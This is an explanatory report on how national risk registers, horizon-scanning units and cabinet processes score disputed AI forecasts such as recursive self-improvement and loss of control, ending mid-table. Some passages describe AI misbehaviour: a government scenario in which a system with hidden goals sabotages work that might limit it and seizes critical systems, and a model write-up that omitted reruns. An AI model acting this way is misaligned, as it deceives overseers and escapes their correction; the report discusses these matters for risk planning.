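# How national risk registers and cabinet processes handle contested AI forecasts

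## What risk registers are and why AI forecasts are disputed

A national risk register is a government's published list of serious national risks, which officials usually score by likelihood and impact. Governments use these lists to decide what to prepare for. Most entries are familiar risks, such as floods, rail accidents and pandemics, and officials can draw on long experience to score many of them. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to score because the experts whom officials consult disagree about what it will be able to do, how soon, and how much damage it would cause.

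The United Kingdom faced this problem publicly on 30 November 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament's Liaison Committee that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds new and better models without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Burnham also passed on the view of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI and advises ministers on its risks. AISI believes, though it is not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Other experts doubt that self-improvement is near. Seven weeks earlier, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, had tested leading models on the work of an AI researcher and concluded that AI was "far from automating AI R&D" (research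 and development). An official drafting the next edition of a risk register must still cover the subject or justify leaving it out.

### What a register is for

The UK government published the latest edition of its public risk list, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. The register is the external version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. It is meant for resilience practitioners, businesses, and voluntary and community organisations that plan for emergencies as part of their work, while households get separate advice.

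Officials distinguish acute risks from chronic ones. An acute risk is a discrete event that requires an emergency response, such as a dam failure. A chronic risk is a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria is a standard example. AI can pose both kinds of risk. The cyberattack that badly disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026 was an acute event, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. A slow handover of decisions to systems that few people understand would be a chronic risk. Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them, might build up for years and then become an emergency within days.

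Every listed risk has a risk owner, the department or agency responsible for assessing it. The choice of owner is fairly obvious for a flood, but AI that improves itself could plausibly fall to the technology department, the interior ministry or the intelligence services, and each would probably frame the danger differently.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability, that anyone can later mark right or wrong. A risk register lists events that officials think are worth preparing for, even if they never happen. Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change that could matter to policy, and scanners may note a possibility without putting a number on it. In a cabinet decision, ministers commit money, change the law or choose to wait. Under collective responsibility, they may argue in private but must publicly support the agreed decision,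 so a minister who thinks a risk score is far too low must still defend the policy based on it.

### No record to count

For floods or rail accidents, analysts usually start from past frequencies. Suppose a river has topped its defences four times in a hundred years of records. An analyst can start with a chance of about 4 per cent a year, then adjust for new housing, higher walls and a changing climate. People will argue over the adjustments, but the record limits how far apart their estimates can reasonably be.

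Nobody has such a record for AI that improves itself without human direction, because it has never happened. Statisticians can still estimate an upper limit on how often such an event occurs. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about 3/*n*. Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, seventy years without the event would put the upper limit at about 4 per cent a year. This calculation assumes that the event was equally likely in every year, so 1976 counts for as much as 2026. Experts dispute whether 2026 resembles earlier years.

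Forecasters therefore rely on judgement and on indirect evidence, which includes trends in test scores, experiments that give AI a researcher's work, and reports from inside AI companies. They disagree about whether a capability will arrive, when it will arrive, what harm would follow, and which evidence counts. Two people can agree on the date but disagree widely about the harm, and a reader cannot tell this from a single score for likelihood or impact.

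### Whether the capability will arrive

Owen and Bye's test is the most direct evidence for the doubters. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, gave two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The results were compared with those of a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But its method was slow, and at similar running times the figure fell to 15 per cent, which most likely came from copying older techniques. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran near-identical experiments, which let chance inflate the results, and Sol's write-up omitted the reruns. Newer models whose training data probably included the published technique did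 better but still did not fully solve the task.

One technique in one area of AI research is limited evidence for a general conclusion, and Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast. Other tests have had similar results, however. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that most tests of AI as a researcher use narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify, which is a general reason for caution.

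Evidence from inside a leading company weighs against this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after unusually close access to the company. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's AI was advancing about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), highlights that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

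These findings are compatible, because AI can make human researchers much faster and still be a poor researcher on its own. The main question is whether AI will go from speeding up researchers to replacing them, and neither study answers it.

Google DeepMind has given two accounts of its progress that are hard to reconcile. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), which covers the lab's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities, as reported in The News International's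 *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Part of the gap comes from different uses of the phrase: Burnham meant AI that works without people, whereas The News International's article describes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. A minister who hears the phrase from both Burnham and the laboratory could easily think that the laboratory had confirmed the warning.

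### When it will arrive

The shortest timelines of late 2026 came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. The term roughly means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers with no AI. The update also gave a 35–65 per cent chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

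The 2027 date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. This matters more to officials than to most readers because a government that acted on the warning might make the forecast wrong. Whoever scores the risk has to decide whether the likelihood already accounts for the government's response.

The group had changed its mind quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely moved, and even the most bullish of them gave only even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029. METR's findings at Anthropic did the most to shift their timelines. Lifland and colleagues took those findings to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November 2026. They then re-estimated the date by several methods. Their full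 model, adjusted to fit the new estimate, gave a median of February 2027, while an extrapolation of how much AI company staff say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The two dates are well over a year apart, though they come from one group looking at much the same facts.

Recent forecasts have also missed in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace their own scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75. Cotra, by contrast, guessed in January 2026 that by the end of the year the best model would have a "time horizon" of 24 hours, meaning that it would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person that long. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast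 much too conservative. METR's latest measurements, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, so the January guess now looks rather good. An official who had rescored the risk every time an expert revised a view in 2026 would have changed the score often without obviously being better informed.

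### What harm would follow

Even people who agreed that AI would run its own research by 2028 would disagree about what to expect next. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025, describes some observers who see a path to rapid acceleration that leaves people less able to understand and control AI, and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher (make it reliably pursue what people intend), and they want a pause. Mowshowitz thinks that self-improvement on this schedule would probably kill everyone.

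Heads of government also disagree. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a compact on AI in 2027. Donald Trump, the US president, posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

UK officials score a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of a risk after excluding highly unlikely variations. This definition is workable for a storm surge, but applying it to self-improving AI requires someone to decide first whether human extinction counts as a highly unlikely variation, which is where experts disagree most. Averaging their views does not help much, because the midpoint between "better software" and "everyone dies" is an outcome that neither camp expects.

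### Which evidence counts

Much of the argument about dates comes back to the time horizon, so its construction matters. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and records how long successful attempts take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that links the chance of success to the human time *t*. In simplified form,

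$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log t)}}$$

where *a* and *b* vary from model to model. The 50 per cent time horizon is the point at which $p$ equals one half, which is $t=e^{a/b}$. It measures how hard a task the model can manage. It does not measure how long the model can work unattended, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do every job, since most jobs are far messier than its tasks.

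Kinniment and colleagues found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, 27 hours would become roughly 270 within a year, or almost seven working weeks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain than the trend, because a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. If that factor carries over to the newest tasks, the 27-hour estimate could mean anything from about 12 to 62 hours. That uncertainty is a problem for any forecast that depends on AI crossing a particular threshold.

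AI progress may also be uneven even if time horizons grow along a smooth exponential line. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* goes further and argues that test scores may only rank models, in which case they cannot show how fast AI is improving.

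A further dispute concerns work that can't be graded automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful. People who think research depends largely on the judgement needed for such work will discount the doubling trend, unless they expect models to acquire that judgement as they acquired coding skills.

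Outsiders cannot inspect some of the most important evidence. Anthropic redacted more than half of the material METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from rival developers, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR's assessment was still the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project's new dates, so officials who treated the two as independent would be counting the same evidence twice.

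### The route through government

A disputed forecast reaches ministers by a fairly regular path. Horizon scanners identify it and describe what it might mean for policy. The risk owner turns it into a scenario specific enough to plan for, and officials score the scenario's likelihood and impact for the classified NSRA, which is the basis for the public register. Scientific advisers tell ministers how confident they can be in the forecast, as AISI did in a letter in November 2026. Ministers then debate the matter in cabinet or a cabinet committee and collectively defend the decision. The order sometimes varies, as when Burnham gave MPs AISI's warning more than four months after the latest register was published, without a new edition.

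## How horizon-scanning units describe AI futures

Before anyone scores an AI forecast for a register, a small team of officials has usually written about it. In the United Kingdom the main team works in the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. Its scanners look "beyond the Parliamentary term", as the office puts it in *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight*. They collect signs of change, sketch several futures, and ask policy teams how well their plans would work in each. They do not have to decide whether a forecast is right.

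### Collecting and sorting signals

The standard manual is the Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* (2024), a set of twelve exercises for officials with little or no experience of futures work. A scan starts with an agreed question. The organisers recruit up to ten scanners from different backgrounds, and each writes about a page a week on one sign of change, how it bears on the question and why it matters, so ten people produce sixty pages in six weeks. Scanners draw on journals, foreign newspapers, social media, expert interviews and other people's scans, and the toolkit advises including an item when in doubt. Organisers also count how many items fall under each heading (political, economic, social and so on), so that technology does not crowd out the rest.

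In the autumn of 2026, one scanner could have filed METR's assessment of Anthropic, and another could have filed Epoch AI's test of AI as a researcher. Nobody has to reconcile the two at this stage.

The group then meets for half a day and places each item on a grid of likelihood against impact. The toolkit labels high-impact, high-likelihood events "vital for planning", but it lists high-impact, low-likelihood events under "medium to low risks", with a note about damage to reputation. A group that thought a disputed AI forecast such as loss of control was improbable would put it in the second category. Under the toolkit's instructions, groups also carry some improbable, high-impact items into the final report, which normally covers four to eight topics, so the forecast can still be included if a member argues for it.

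The next exercise is driver mapping, in which participants plot the forces behind change by how important each one is and how certain its outcome is. They act now on forces that are important and certain, "park" those that are unimportant and certain, and keep track of those that are unimportant and uncertain. Forces that are both important and uncertain are called critical uncertainties and become the basis for scenarios. A group that cannot agree how likely something is cannot place it on the likelihood grid, but in driver mapping that disagreement is a reason to give it more attention.

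### Building scenarios and testing policies

Officials turn each critical uncertainty into an axis between two opposite outcomes, such as tight control of AI by a few companies and wide access for everyone. In the simplest version, they cross two independent axes and describe the four resulting worlds. With *n* axes, there are 2ⁿ possible worlds.

According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the first AI scenarios had five axes, which gave 32 possible combinations. Officials checked every outcome against every other and removed the incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. They did not vote on likelihood, so a scenario's inclusion in the final set does not indicate how probable it is.

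Policy teams use the scenarios for stress-testing, which civil servants also call wind-tunnelling. In a workshop of up to two hours, each group takes one scenario as given and marks every policy as robust, redundant or in need of modification. Participants may not change the scenario to make a policy work. A plan to retrain office workers, for instance, might be redundant if AI stalls and far too small if AI replaces most of them. Policies that work in some scenarios but not others can become contingency plans. Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016) describes the purpose as working with uncertainty "rather than trying to resolve it".

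### The October 2023 paper

The UK Government Office for Science published *Future risks of frontier AI* on 25 October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper drew on more than 50 experts and covered "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It built its scenarios for 2030 around five critical uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate.

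The experts were asked when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) would arrive. They gave dates from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. Officials did not average these answers, pointing out that many of those who expected it soon had a commercial interest in it, that surveys used different definitions, and that quantitative forecasts often miss the effects of regulation and public acceptance. They described five futures without assigning probabilities.

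Two of the five scenarios involved very advanced AI, with open-source agents that anybody could misuse in one and a company's "AGI" that nobody could fully evaluate in the other. In the other three, automation hit the workforce, criminals exploited a crowded market of middling systems, and AI fell short of expectations. Officials deliberately left out largely benign futures and new government interventions because they wanted scenarios that would test policies, so the set would be far too pessimistic if read as a forecast.

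The office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, and added that "many experts see this as highly unlikely". To pose such a threat, AI would have to outpace safeguards, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. The main text does not give a percentage for "highly unlikely", although UK intelligence analysts have a probability yardstick that ties the phrase to a numerical range.

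The wording, which took months of consultation, joins a statement about evidence to a report of opinion, and readers could pick whichever they preferred. Within days, City AM's *No10* ran under a headline about being unable to rule out an existential threat, and gave "highly unlikely" in the text below. It also attributed that judgement to experts in the Government Office for Science, when the office had been reporting what many outside experts thought.

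According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the government published the paper alongside a separate report on the risks of generative AI up to 2025, which drew on intelligence assessments. The short-range threat assessment and the long-range scenarios therefore appeared in separate documents that used different methods.

### Assumptions that events overtook

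The full scenarios, in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), are dated January 2024 but were not published until April 2025. The report was written quickly to meet the summit deadline and includes a warning that parts of it might soon become outdated, which they did.

The clearest case is AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. In 2023 the office noted that AutoGPT, the best-known example, often got stuck in a loop, and that agents would need substantial research before they could manage more than basic tasks. In one scenario, an open-source breakthrough led to highly capable agents in the late 2020s. By June 2026 the office wrote that AI systems already operated with high autonomy, and the strongest of them came from a few large companies.

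"AI Disappoints", the pessimistic scenario for 2030, aged worst and was out of date by the middle of the decade. In it, AI in 2030 still struggled with multi-step tasks and usually needed close human oversight. Its 2026 replacement, "Slow Burn", also describes slowing progress, but in it AI writes nearly all code by 2030.

Most experts consulted in 2023 thought open-source models would not catch up with the leading laboratories, and the office's list of likely frontier developers contained only American and British names. Open-source models are still behind, but the office's 2026 evidence puts the lag at around three months and describes China as the leader in models that anyone can download. The 2023 paper also cited an estimate that demand for high-quality language data would outstrip supply by 2026. The later version says that public human-written text may run out before 2030.

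### The 2026 update

The new scenarios appeared on 15 June 2026, and the office prepared them with AISI and the technology department. It kept the method and most of the uncertainties, but split the effect on jobs from the level of adoption, which made six axes. Officials scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each axis:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
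|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores describe the scenarios and are not measurements. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of 2026. The scores are also slightly inconsistent. In an annex, the access score for Slow Burn rises from 1 to 2, but in the scenario itself it is 3.

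The likelihood of each scenario is again outside the scope. Officials did make probability judgements in the evidence annex, however, where they wrote that human-level capability in high-risk fields such as hacking would "likely precede robust alignment solutions".

Descriptions of catastrophic risk have become starker since 2023. The 2023 scenario closest to Take-Off scored 4 out of 5 for safety, although testers could not settle their worries about its AGI. Take-Off scores 1. Its leading system has acquired hidden goals during training, sabotages work that might limit it, and controls critical systems while its operators dismiss the warning signs. The key findings now state that AI could cause serious, "potentially even existential harms, without government intervention", and no longer add that many experts think this highly unlikely. Still, no scenario shows the catastrophe happening,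 and the existential threat appears only in the outlook to 2040, as the most extreme possible outcome.

Timing is a bigger weakness. The toolkit recommends setting scenarios at least five years ahead, preferably ten to twenty, but the update covered less than five years when published. In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onwards. Five months later, the AI Futures Project thought something very similar could well arrive before 2028. The fastest official scenario is slower than the shortest timelines of late 2026, so a department could test its plans against all five scenarios without testing them against the faster, disputed timeline.

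The update already contained some of the evidence for fast progress. It reports that METR's time horizon grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. The annex gives a doubling time of about seven months, based on older studies. Officials reasonably warned against extrapolating from any single benchmark, but a reader who relied on the seven-month figure would have expected far slower progress than the update itself reports.

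### Ratings in Canada and scanning in Singapore

Canada's foresight unit was more willing to ask for numbers. Policy Horizons Canada's *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) describes 35 possible disruptions as if they had already happened. About 500 officials, stakeholders and foresight experts then rated the likelihood, impact and possible timing of each. They also marked which other disruptions each would make more likely.

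"Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked sixth for combined likelihood and impact. Respondents put it six years away, around 2030, KION reported. Cyberattacks that disable critical infrastructure ranked fourth, and respondents put them four years away. The top entry, in which people cannot tell what is true, also partly concerns AI, because the unit pointed to AI's ability to generate realistic and divisive content.

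This gives a minister something to rank, but the results are hard to interpret. The respondents were a broad group rather than a panel of AI specialists, so sixth place mostly reflects how worried well-informed generalists were in 2024. The combined ranking doesn't show whether AI placed high because respondents thought trouble was likely or because they thought it would be severe. The single figure of six years doesn't show whether they broadly agreed or were split between two years and ten. The survey also predates most of the evidence behind the forecasts of late 2026. Canada's publications catalogue lists Policy Horizons Canada's report as an annual but shows only the 2024 issue. The unit returned to the subject in *Foresight on AI* (2025), which explores what could shape AI's capabilities, adoption and use.

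Singapore puts its horizon scanners closer to the security services than Britain does. Its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, which began in 2004, belongs to the secretariat that coordinates national security under the prime minister. Its analysts use shared software to gather weak signals and pass them between agencies, to help the government avoid strategic surprises. A separate Centre for Strategic Futures does longer-range work. In Britain, the main foresight team works for the chief scientific adviser, while the Cabinet Office runs the risk assessment behind the register. Singapore's arrangement probably puts fewer steps between a scanner and someone who can act. But much of the output stays inside government, so outsiders can't easily judge how the programme has handled AI.

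### What a finance minister can do with a scenario

Scenarios let experts who disagree about a forecast plan together without anyone having to concede. Arguing about the probability first would probably take up the whole meeting. A Treasury official who thinks Take-Off is far-fetched can still work out which parts of the welfare budget would fail in it, alongside a colleague who expects it by 2028.

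The trouble starts when money is short. Take two programmes of equal cost, with invented figures. A programme to contain rogue AI would prevent £10 billion of losses if AI takes off and nothing otherwise. A retraining programme would prevent £1 billion of losses if AI does not take off and nothing if it does. If *p* is the chance of take-off, containment is the better buy on average when

$$10p > 1-p$$

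which means when *p* is above about 9 per cent. An adviser who believes 5 per cent and one who believes 15 per cent will recommend opposite budgets, and five well-written scenarios cannot tell the minister which of them is right.

Adding percentages to the existing scenarios would not be a simple solution. Officials designed them to overlap and expect the real future to combine elements of several, so the probabilities need not add up to 100. The scenarios also leave out UK policy, which is what a finance minister is deciding.

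The office defends the omission by arguing that uncertainty, "unlike risk", cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. This seems too strong for AI. Data resolved part of the uncertainty between 2023 and 2026, which is why officials dropped "AI Disappoints". Forecasters can also assign probabilities to the rest, though their estimates change a lot.

Departments may end up choosing probabilities without saying so. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it treated high AI capability as a baseline and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the question for health was how the UK would deploy advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. That may well be sensible, but for planning purposes the department had given a slowdown a probability of zero, through a choice about workshop design that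 ministers were unlikely to notice.

### Whether scans change decisions

There is little evidence that any of this changes policy, and most of the evidence comes from the people who run the exercises. The office reports that departments have used its AI scenarios widely and that they are in regular demand, but this does not show that the scenarios affected policy. The health department's case study describes how staff chose scenarios, interviewed clinicians and regulators, and refined the results, but does not mention a policy that changed.

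The best example in the toolkit is a Food Standards Agency exercise on the future of the food system, not AI. The agency invited 300 people from academia, government, industry and charities to answer several rounds of questions. Even in this example, the results informed a decision about what to study, focusing the agency's research programme for the next two years.

The office expects futures work to produce new ideas, help avoid bad ones and bring assumptions into the open, but it concedes that proving afterwards that the work caused these benefits "will be hard". It advises involving decision-makers from the start instead of handing them a finished report. Thirteen departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, contributed to the 2026 scenario workshops, but the acknowledgements list organisations, so it is unclear whether any minister took part.

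## How a national risk register scores a risk

The UK register plots most risks as a single point on a grid, with one score for likelihood and one for impact. Foresight officials, by contrast, can keep five possible futures open at once. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, assesses floods, cyberattacks and power failures using the same steps so that planners can compare them. A contested AI risk would have to go through those steps too.

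### Getting onto the list

The most detailed account of the early steps is internal guidance, apparently from the 2019 assessment, that the UK government gave to the Covid-19 public inquiry. A department that wants to add a risk writes a rationale and cites its sources. A cross-government steering group then considers whether the scenario has consequences that no listed risk covers, and whether it is much more likely than listed risks with similar consequences. It also considers where the scenario would probably land on the matrix and what that would mean for planning, so members discuss a rough score before anyone calculates the actual one.

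The scenario must also meet the legal definition of a civil emergency or otherwise seriously threaten national security. There should generally be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year. For an attack, it is enough to have credible evidence that somebody has the intent and capability and that the country is vulnerable. Officials avoid listing several scenarios with very similar consequences, because they plan for common consequences, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, whatever the cause.

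Scenarios that do not qualify become "risks under review". The guidance lists five reasons: the impact would not challenge central government, the chance is below the threshold, a more likely risk has similar effects, the description is too specific to assess, or there is not enough evidence. The last reason could easily apply to a disputed AI forecast. The scoring therefore excludes both scenarios that officials think are nearly impossible and scenarios they can't assess, although the latter might be quite likely.

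For each risk on the list, the owner first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. It has to be challenging but plausible, and should rest on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent. Every owner writes a worst case so that nobody compares the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The scenarios are fairly specific: the current one for river flooding is a two-week event in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

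### Estimating likelihood

The owner estimates the chance that the scenario will occur at least once within a set period and converts the percentage into a score from 1 to 5. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) matches the scores to the phrases of the intelligence analysts' probability yardstick:

| Score | Chance within the period | Yardstick phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Remote chance (0–5%) |
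| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance (0–5%) |
| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance (0–5%) |
| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely (5–25%) |
| 5 | Over 25% | Unlikely (25–35%), realistic probability (40–50%), likely or probable (55–75%), highly likely (80–90%), almost certain (95–100%) |

The top score starts at only 25 per cent because the assessment covers relatively low-likelihood events. As a result, an event that analysts call "unlikely" can get the maximum score. "Remote chance" covers three different scores, so a minister who hears only the phrase cannot tell a 4 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent one.

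In 2023 the Government Office for Science reported that many experts thought an existential threat from AI "highly unlikely". On the yardstick, that phrase corresponds to a likelihood score of 4, the same as a catastrophic pandemic in the 2026 register, which is almost certainly not what the experts meant. Officials also exclude "highly unlikely" variations when they write a reasonable worst case. If they applied the yardstick literally, they would have to exclude anything with a chance of 25 per cent or less, which would remove most of the register.

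For accidents and natural hazards, owners use data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of the target, and combine the three into one percentage. The register gives no formula for this. The simplest method would be to multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50 per cent chance that a group will try to attack a water company within two years, a 30 per cent chance that it has the skill if it tries, and a 20 per cent chance that a skilled attempt gets through:

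$$0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.03$$

The result is 3 per cent, a score of 3. If AI tools raised the chance of sufficient skill to 90 per cent, the result would be 9 per cent and the score would be 4. AI can affect the register relatively easily in this way, because people can accept that hacking has become easier without agreeing about superintelligence. The method is less useful if an AI system causes harm that no person intended, because there is no attacker whose intent officials can assess.

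### Attack or accident

Officials assess malicious risks over two years and all others over five. If the chance of an event is the same in every year, *p*, then the chance of at least one occurrence in *T* years is

$$P_T = 1-(1-p)^T$$

If the annual probability *p* is 2 per cent, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 4 per cent over two years, which scores 3, and 9.6 per cent over five years, which scores 4.

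If an AI agent shuts down a hospital network, its score depends on the cause. If a criminal directed the agent, the incident is a cyberattack with a two-year window. If the agent made a mistake during routine maintenance, it is a system failure with a five-year window. The harm to patients is the same and the annual chance could be too, but the system failure would score higher because its window is longer. Investigators might not know the cause for weeks, and officials have to choose a category years in advance.

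The gap is not limited to an annual chance of 2 per cent. Any constant annual chance between roughly 1.0 and 2.5 per cent scores 3 as an attack and 4 as an accident, and the same one-point gap appears between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent and between 5.6 and 13.4 per cent. Each middle band is five times as wide as the one below it, and the longer window multiplies a small chance by about 2.5, so the classification changes the score over more than half of the range on a logarithmic scale.

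The gap can be larger if the risk is growing, as people with short AI timelines expect. Suppose a risk has a 0.2 per cent chance of happening this year, and that chance triples every year. Over two years the total chance is 0.8 per cent, which scores 2. Over five years it is about 23 per cent, which scores 4 and is close to a 5.

The Cabinet Office's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that malicious risks have the shorter window because they can change much more quickly. That reasoning is sensible, but it applies equally to AI accidents. Shortening their window would exclude the later years, where most of the disputed danger lies, but keeping it at five years would require officials to forecast AI capabilities in 2031.

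Changes to the time window also make editions hard to compare. The 2020 register used the same five bands but plotted the chance of each scenario occurring within the next year. A hazard with a steady 2 per cent annual chance would therefore have scored 3 in 2020 and 4 today.

### Scoring impact

Owners assess harm along seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour (which includes public outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They score each from 0 to 5, mostly for effects within the UK, and officials combine the results into one overall score. According to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences drive the total. The published thresholds for deaths and economic cost are:

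| Impact score | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The scale stops at 5, so a disaster that kills 1,500 people gets the same score for deaths as one that kills everyone in the country. Experts who disagree about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction may therefore agree on its impact score, provided they all accept that some plausible version would kill more than 1,000 people. But a finance minister comparing two risks scored 5 would not see from the scores that one would kill tens of thousands of times as many people as the other. Any remaining argument would be about likelihood, for which the evidence is weakest.

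### Expert challenge and the matrix

Experts from industry, charities, academia and government then review the owner's work. They correct or add to the information, point out uncertainty, help to resolve inconsistent impact scores and identify long-term trends. The older guidance lists ten review groups, on subjects such as cyber, natural hazards and behavioural science. None was specifically for AI, though the cyber group could presumably have covered some of it. The Cabinet Office says it includes a wide range of voices to avoid groupthink. The published method does not cover what happens when reviewers give very different probabilities, and combining several experts' estimates is itself difficult.

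Officials finally plot the risk as a dot on a matrix, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Both scales are logarithmic, so one step to the right means a risk about five times as likely. Officials also rate their confidence in each score, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that might change the result. Lines from the dot show the uncertainty, and a line showing the full uncertainty about AI loss of control might cross the whole matrix.

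The main matrix shows only the dots, and the lines are on the individual risk pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 edition added a mass IT outage like the one the security company CrowdStrike caused in 2024. The Cabinet Office plots it in the 5–25 per cent column, but the matrix does not show how sure officials were. Some dots are averages. For security or commercial reasons, officials group the most sensitive risks and plot the mean of their scores, so a group of one risk scored 1 and another scored 5 would appear as a 3.

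### Who decides what is too unlikely

If a scenario seems too improbable, the steering group can refuse to admit it, or the risk's owner can choose a milder version when writing the worst case. Cabinet Office staff and expert reviewers can object to the owner's choice, but the owner still writes the scenario.

The formal threshold for including a risk is an annual chance of 1 in 100,000, so an estimate of only 1 in 10,000 for an AI catastrophe would be ten times the threshold. The guidance also gives the threshold as 0.00001 per cent, but that is 1 in 10 million. With either figure, officials would struggle to exclude a serious AI scenario on probability alone, unless they were far more confident than most of the experts they consult that it would not happen. They could more easily leave it out for lack of evidence, or because the government mainly classifies AI as a chronic risk.

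The owner's choice of version probably matters more. Here are three versions of an AI failure, with invented figures:

| Version | Chance in five years | Harm | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
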